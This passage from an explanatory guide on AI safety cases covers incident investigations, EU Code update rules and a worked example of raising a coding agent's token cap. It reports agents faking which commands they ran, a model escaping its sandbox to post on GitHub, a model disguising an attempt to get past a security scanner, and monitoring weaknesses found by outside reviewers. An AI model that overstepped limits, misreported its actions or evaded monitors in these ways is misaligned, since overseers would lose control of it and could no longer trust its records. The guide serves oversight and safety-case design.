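The investigators found that some agents learned to make it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. About 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained successful fakes, all small in scale. OpenAI's technical report, by contrast, says none of the attempts OpenAI saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may refer to different records. Either way, the coding agent's company should compare transcripts with network and server logs, as the fourth layer of OpenAI's new system does.

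The investigation also had limits. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

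A separate pilot review tested OpenAI's safeguards more directly. METR and Redwood announced on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers haven't verified this. A safety case that cites the fixes should therefore present them as OpenAI's claim until someone outside the company has repeated the attacks.

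According to The Decoder, METR proposes more thorough investigations after incidents, which would include tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI.

### Who can demand the evidence?

METR describes three company safety policies that express an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, but this gives outsiders no right to see any records. The strongest formal powers come from the EU's AI Act, which lets the AI Office request documents from a developer and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide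 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office could ask the developer of the coding agent's model for test results and details of its safeguards. But the company that uses the agent holds the token counts, firewall settings and review records, and that company may not be a model developer under the Act. Its safety case would still need someone independent to inspect those settings and records.

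Illinois's SB 315 won't require outside auditors until 2028, which is too late for the coding agent's six-month deployment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The pilot by METR and Redwood shows what these evaluators might find, but it took place earlier that year, so it isn't evidence that either company has kept its pledge. Evaluators who can choose which records to examine, return to test the fixes and publish without the company's approval could verify a safety case much better than those who see only selected transcripts.

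The coding agent's company can include those terms in its contract with an auditor now. The auditor should receive the specification, read-only access to the server and network logs, and permission to trigger a test alert without warning the staff on duty. The contract should also let the auditor report any breach directly to the board.

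## Update the limits and the safety case

Suppose that in January 2027, two months into the coding agent's deployment, its users ask to raise the token cap from 20 million to 100 million per task because the agent keeps running out of tokens on large repairs. The new cap would be two and a half times the 40 million tokens at which the company tested the agent. Under the specification, nobody may raise the cap until the company has revised and approved the safety case, so someone has to work out which parts need revising.

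### The EU Code's update rules

A company that signs the EU Code has to consider such changes when it writes its first Model Report, because Measure 7.2 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires it to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold". For example, the developer of the coding agent's model might list "a customer can spend more than 40 million tokens on one task".

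Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the listed conditions has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
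- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because testers have found a much better method.

A company may therefore need to update its report when a rival's similar model escapes from a sandbox, even if the company itself has changed nothing.

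The deadline for an update depends on the change. Before a developer puts a deliberate change to a model on the market, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment, though it can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. A developer would probably have to update before offering customers five times as many tokens. The argument that a bigger budget isn't a change "to a model" is weak, because the Code's terms are supposed to be read in light of their purpose. The stricter deadline wouldn't apply if the developer gave the bigger budget only to its own staff.

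For its most capable models on the market, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The exception for unchanged models doesn't include the word "materially", so read literally, it wouldn't apply after even a small change.

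The company must give the AI Office access to an update within five business days of confirming it. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it immediately sends an interim report that includes the justification. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

### How much change is "material"?

The Code, with good reason, doesn't put a number on "materially" or "reasonable". Extra tokens help models much more with hacking than with medical conversations, so a rule that required an update whenever inference compute doubled would produce pointless paperwork for a medical chatbot. A company could also avoid the rule by raising its compute budget 90% at a time.

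Some exact rules in Anthropic's first policy worked badly. The policy required new tests every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer", which was meant to ensure that tests gave a warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff had spent the time improving their elicitation. It also couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work.

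But the three-day delay also shows why exact rules are useful. Anthropic could see that it had missed the deadline, and it said so publicly. If the rule had only required tests within a "reasonable" time, nobody could have shown that they were three days late. A company with a release planned also has an interest in deciding that a change isn't material. And because the Code's deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of a problem, slow monitoring gives it more time. The Code sets exact deadlines elsewhere, giving companies two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

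The general wording is probably right for a code that covers many models, since companies can supply the numbers themselves. If a developer lists "more than 40 million tokens on one task" under Measure 7.2, exceeding that figure is grounds for an update, with no need to argue about whether the increase is material. Measure 1.2 also lets companies use inference compute to decide when to run lighter tests between full assessments. But an exact condition binds only the company that writes it, so most companies will prefer vague ones unless the AI Office asks for numbers.

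### Update rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code and also have their own rules. The table compares the Code with version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| | EU Code | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular updates | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed interval |
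| Reason for an extra update | Something has materially undermined the justification | A model is significantly more capable, or poses significantly greater risks, than those already analysed | A significant change in deployment conditions means the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Deadline for the extra update | Before release for a deliberate change, otherwise a reasonable time | On public release, or within 30 days of identifying the risk in an internal model | Before deployment |
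| Would five times the inference compute require one? | Yes, if the change is material | Probably not before the next Risk Report | Probably, if the model might then reach a capability threshold |

Anthropic's rule for extra updates concerns new models, so it could easily fail to cover a new compute budget for an existing model. OpenAI's rule fits the coding agent's situation better, although its examples are fine-tuning, the release of weights and "significant new features". OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities, and it promises to reassess its tests as methods improve.

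Anthropic has more freedom to change its safeguards than the coding agent's company. It promises either to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. It could therefore relax a safeguard and explain the change up to six months later, though it says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. This delay may be practical for a company-wide report, but a safety case that depends on the safeguard would be wrong in the meantime.

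The policies themselves also need updates. Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and kept a public log of the changes. OpenAI's framework still dates from April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI promised a new version in August, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the current one dates back to 2023.

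The new version had apparently not come out by mid-November. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, on 5 November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model released to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI therefore has at least two models at a level for which its published framework has no safeguard standard, and readers have to look for that standard in announcements about particular models. The delay also affects OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, because OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach and applies parts of it in the newer one.

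### Dynamic safety cases

Finding everything in a safety case that a change affects is harder than deciding to update it. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which link claims to monitored measurements so that the claims affected by a change are flagged. The safety performance indicators in the previous section are links of this kind.

The coding agent's company could keep its claims in a database, with the model version, token budget, tools and date for each piece of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* similarly calls for timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions. If someone proposed a cap of 100 million tokens, software would flag every claim whose evidence covers only budgets up to 40 million.

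*A Structured Approach* also allows a developer to argue that a new configuration is as safe as the old one. This argument could work for a bug fix in the agent's text editor, but not for a larger token budget, which is likely to make the agent better at attacks. If the budget increases, the developer has to show again that the agent can't produce an attack.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that assurance should last only while its assumptions hold, and that a material change should downgrade it automatically. It also warns auditors not to overreact to changes, since companies may update AI systems far more often than other regulated products. If every new line in a system prompt suspended the safety case, engineers would soon look for ways around the process. The paper therefore proposes checking claims about fast-changing things, such as configuration, continuously and automatically,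 and reviewing claims about slower-changing things less often.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that without such a mechanism, a safety case "degrades silently". It recommends that every operational safety case define when someone must reassess it and when it no longer holds. Its examples of reasons to reassess include model updates, jumps in capability, changes in deployment scope and new information about threats. More inference compute isn't on the list, so a writer should add it.

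Software can mark a claim only if somebody has recorded what the claim depends on. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that people should link the token budget to network isolation as well as to the agent's hacking ability. The link to hacking ability is obvious, but few people would make the link to network isolation, because the firewall has the same rules whatever the budget.

### OpenAI's long-running model

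In July, OpenAI described the internal model whose limited rollout had revealed failures that earlier tests missed. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model found a way out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later records built on its method. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised part of its next one to get past the scanner.

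Earlier models stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them, so a claim that the sandbox kept models off the internet would have looked well supported. That claim would have become false when OpenAI tried a more persistent model, even though nobody had weakened the sandbox.

OpenAI paused access while it turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the following weeks.

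This was a sensible order of work, but the evidence for restoring access is hard to assess. OpenAI didn't publish the number of replays or the share of actions caught, and the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour. In one of the missed "low-severity" actions, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. Under the coding agent's safety case, that attempt would break the permissions condition and stop the task. OpenAI also lets the user decide whether a paused session should continue, although the user may be impatient to see the result. It has kept adjusting the safeguards so that they interrupt less often, and it should repeat the replays after each adjustment.

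### Raise the coding agent's token cap

The coding agent's company now has a reason to include isolation in its review. The owner of the safety case goes through the claims and finds that the request affects most of them:

| Claim | Effect of a 100-million-token cap | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One copy can't produce a working attack within one task | Lapses, because the tests stopped at 40 million tokens | Both problem sets at 200 million tokens, to keep the same twofold margin |
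| Repeated attempts can't succeed by luck | Lapses, because each attempt may be stronger | A new limit on the number of tasks |
| The agent can't reach outside addresses or other tasks | Lapses, because the escape tests used 20 million tokens | Escape tests with an unfixable bug and twice the new cap |
| Reviewers catch 95% of planted flaws | Uncertain, because the changes will be longer | Planted flaws in longer changes |
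| The deployed agent is the one the company tested | Stands, because the model, tools and scaffolding are the same | None beyond the usual checks |

The request also has to include the ten-hour limit on running time. At 2.2 million tokens an hour, that limit stops a task at about 22 million tokens, so raising the token cap alone would have almost no effect. A 100-million-token task would take about 45 hours.

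The old cap stays in force while the company runs the tests. Engineers can split a large repair into smaller tasks, as long as a colleague reviews and merges the code between tasks. The tests go beyond anything the safety case covers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had serious incidents during tests. The company therefore runs them on separate machines that hold none of its code and can reach only the model server, and someone watches each test throughout.

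The company runs the capability tests first, because a failure there would make the others unnecessary at this budget. Running all 160 problems at 200 million tokens each uses up to 32 billion tokens, or about $27,000 at the Opus price. The company also has to check the 40% score at which it expects its argument to fail, because that figure came from a dozen other models with smaller budgets, and a weaker model might solve a hard problem with more tokens. Rerunning the three models closest to 40% costs about $82,000 at the same price. None of those that score below 40% solves a hard problem, so the stopping limit remains 22%.

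The company tests the agent at an intermediate budget too:

| Tokens per problem | Cap this would support | Score on the 100 easier problems | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 20 million | 18% | 0 of 60 |
| 80 million | 40 million | 21% | 0 of 60 |
| 200 million | 100 million | 25% | 0 of 60 |

The company rejects the 100-million-token cap because 25% is over the limit. The limit applies even though the agent solved no hard problems, because the company set it to give a warning before the agent solves one. A cap of 40 million tokens passes narrowly, so the company continues with the other tests at that cap.

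In the escape tests, the agent doesn't escape in any of 1,000 runs of 80 million tokens each. The runs cost about $68,000 in total, and the true escape rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In the review test, engineers first get 30 minutes for each of the longer changes and miss six of 30 planted flaws, which is over the threshold of five. With 50 minutes, they miss one. The company therefore raises the minimum reading time to 50 minutes and has to reduce the number of tasks to make room for it.

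By 10 February, the agent has started 5,000 of its 10,000 permitted tasks and used 100 billion of its 200 billion tokens. The company keeps the token limit but cuts the remaining tasks to 2,500, which doubles the average number of tokens available for each. Until the end of April, this means about 45 tasks per working day and 38 hours of reviewing, which the ten reviewers can just manage. The risk may change even though the total compute doesn't, since one long run can sometimes solve a problem that two shorter runs can't. The claim based on sixty failures is still the weakest in the safety case, because those failures can't rule out a small chance of success on each attempt.

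The agent passed so narrowly that it could fail a later test by chance. If its true score is 21%, a monthly test with 100 problems has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the 22% limit. The company switches to 400 problems, which halves the allowance for sampling error and raises the limit to 26%. The chance of a false alarm falls below 1%, at a cost of about $27,000 a month. The 22% limit still applies to the agent's 25% score at the refused cap, because that score came from only 100 problems and needs the larger allowance. The engineers can apply again with a 400-problem test at 200 million tokens, and the company should agree before the test to accept the result.

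The new cap also means that some tasks will run overnight, so the company needs someone on duty who can stop the agent. Five engineers use the larger budget for two weeks before the other 35 get it, in case the tests have missed something. The change record includes the refused request as well as the approved one, so the next person who wants 100 million tokens can see what the company has already tried:

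| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, 10 February 2027, replacing 1.0 |
| Request | Raise the token cap from 20 million to 100 million per task, for large repairs |
| Decision | 100 million refused, because the agent scored 25% against a limit of 22%; 40 million approved |
| Other limits changed | Running time from 10 to 20 hours; minimum review from 30 to 50 minutes; remaining tasks from 5,000 to 2,500 |
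| Monthly test | 400 easier problems and 60 hard ones at 80 million tokens each; stop above 26% or after any hard problem solved |
| Claims supported again | Capability within one task, isolation, human review |
| Claims unchanged | The deployed agent is the one the company tested |
| Open doubts | Success by luck over many tasks; an escape rate of up to 0.3% |
| Rollout | Five engineers until 24 February, then all 40 if no indicator crosses its threshold |
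| Approved by | The owner of the safety case, who does not use the agent |
| Valid until | 30 April 2027, or until someone proposes to exceed a tested condition or an indicator crosses its threshold |
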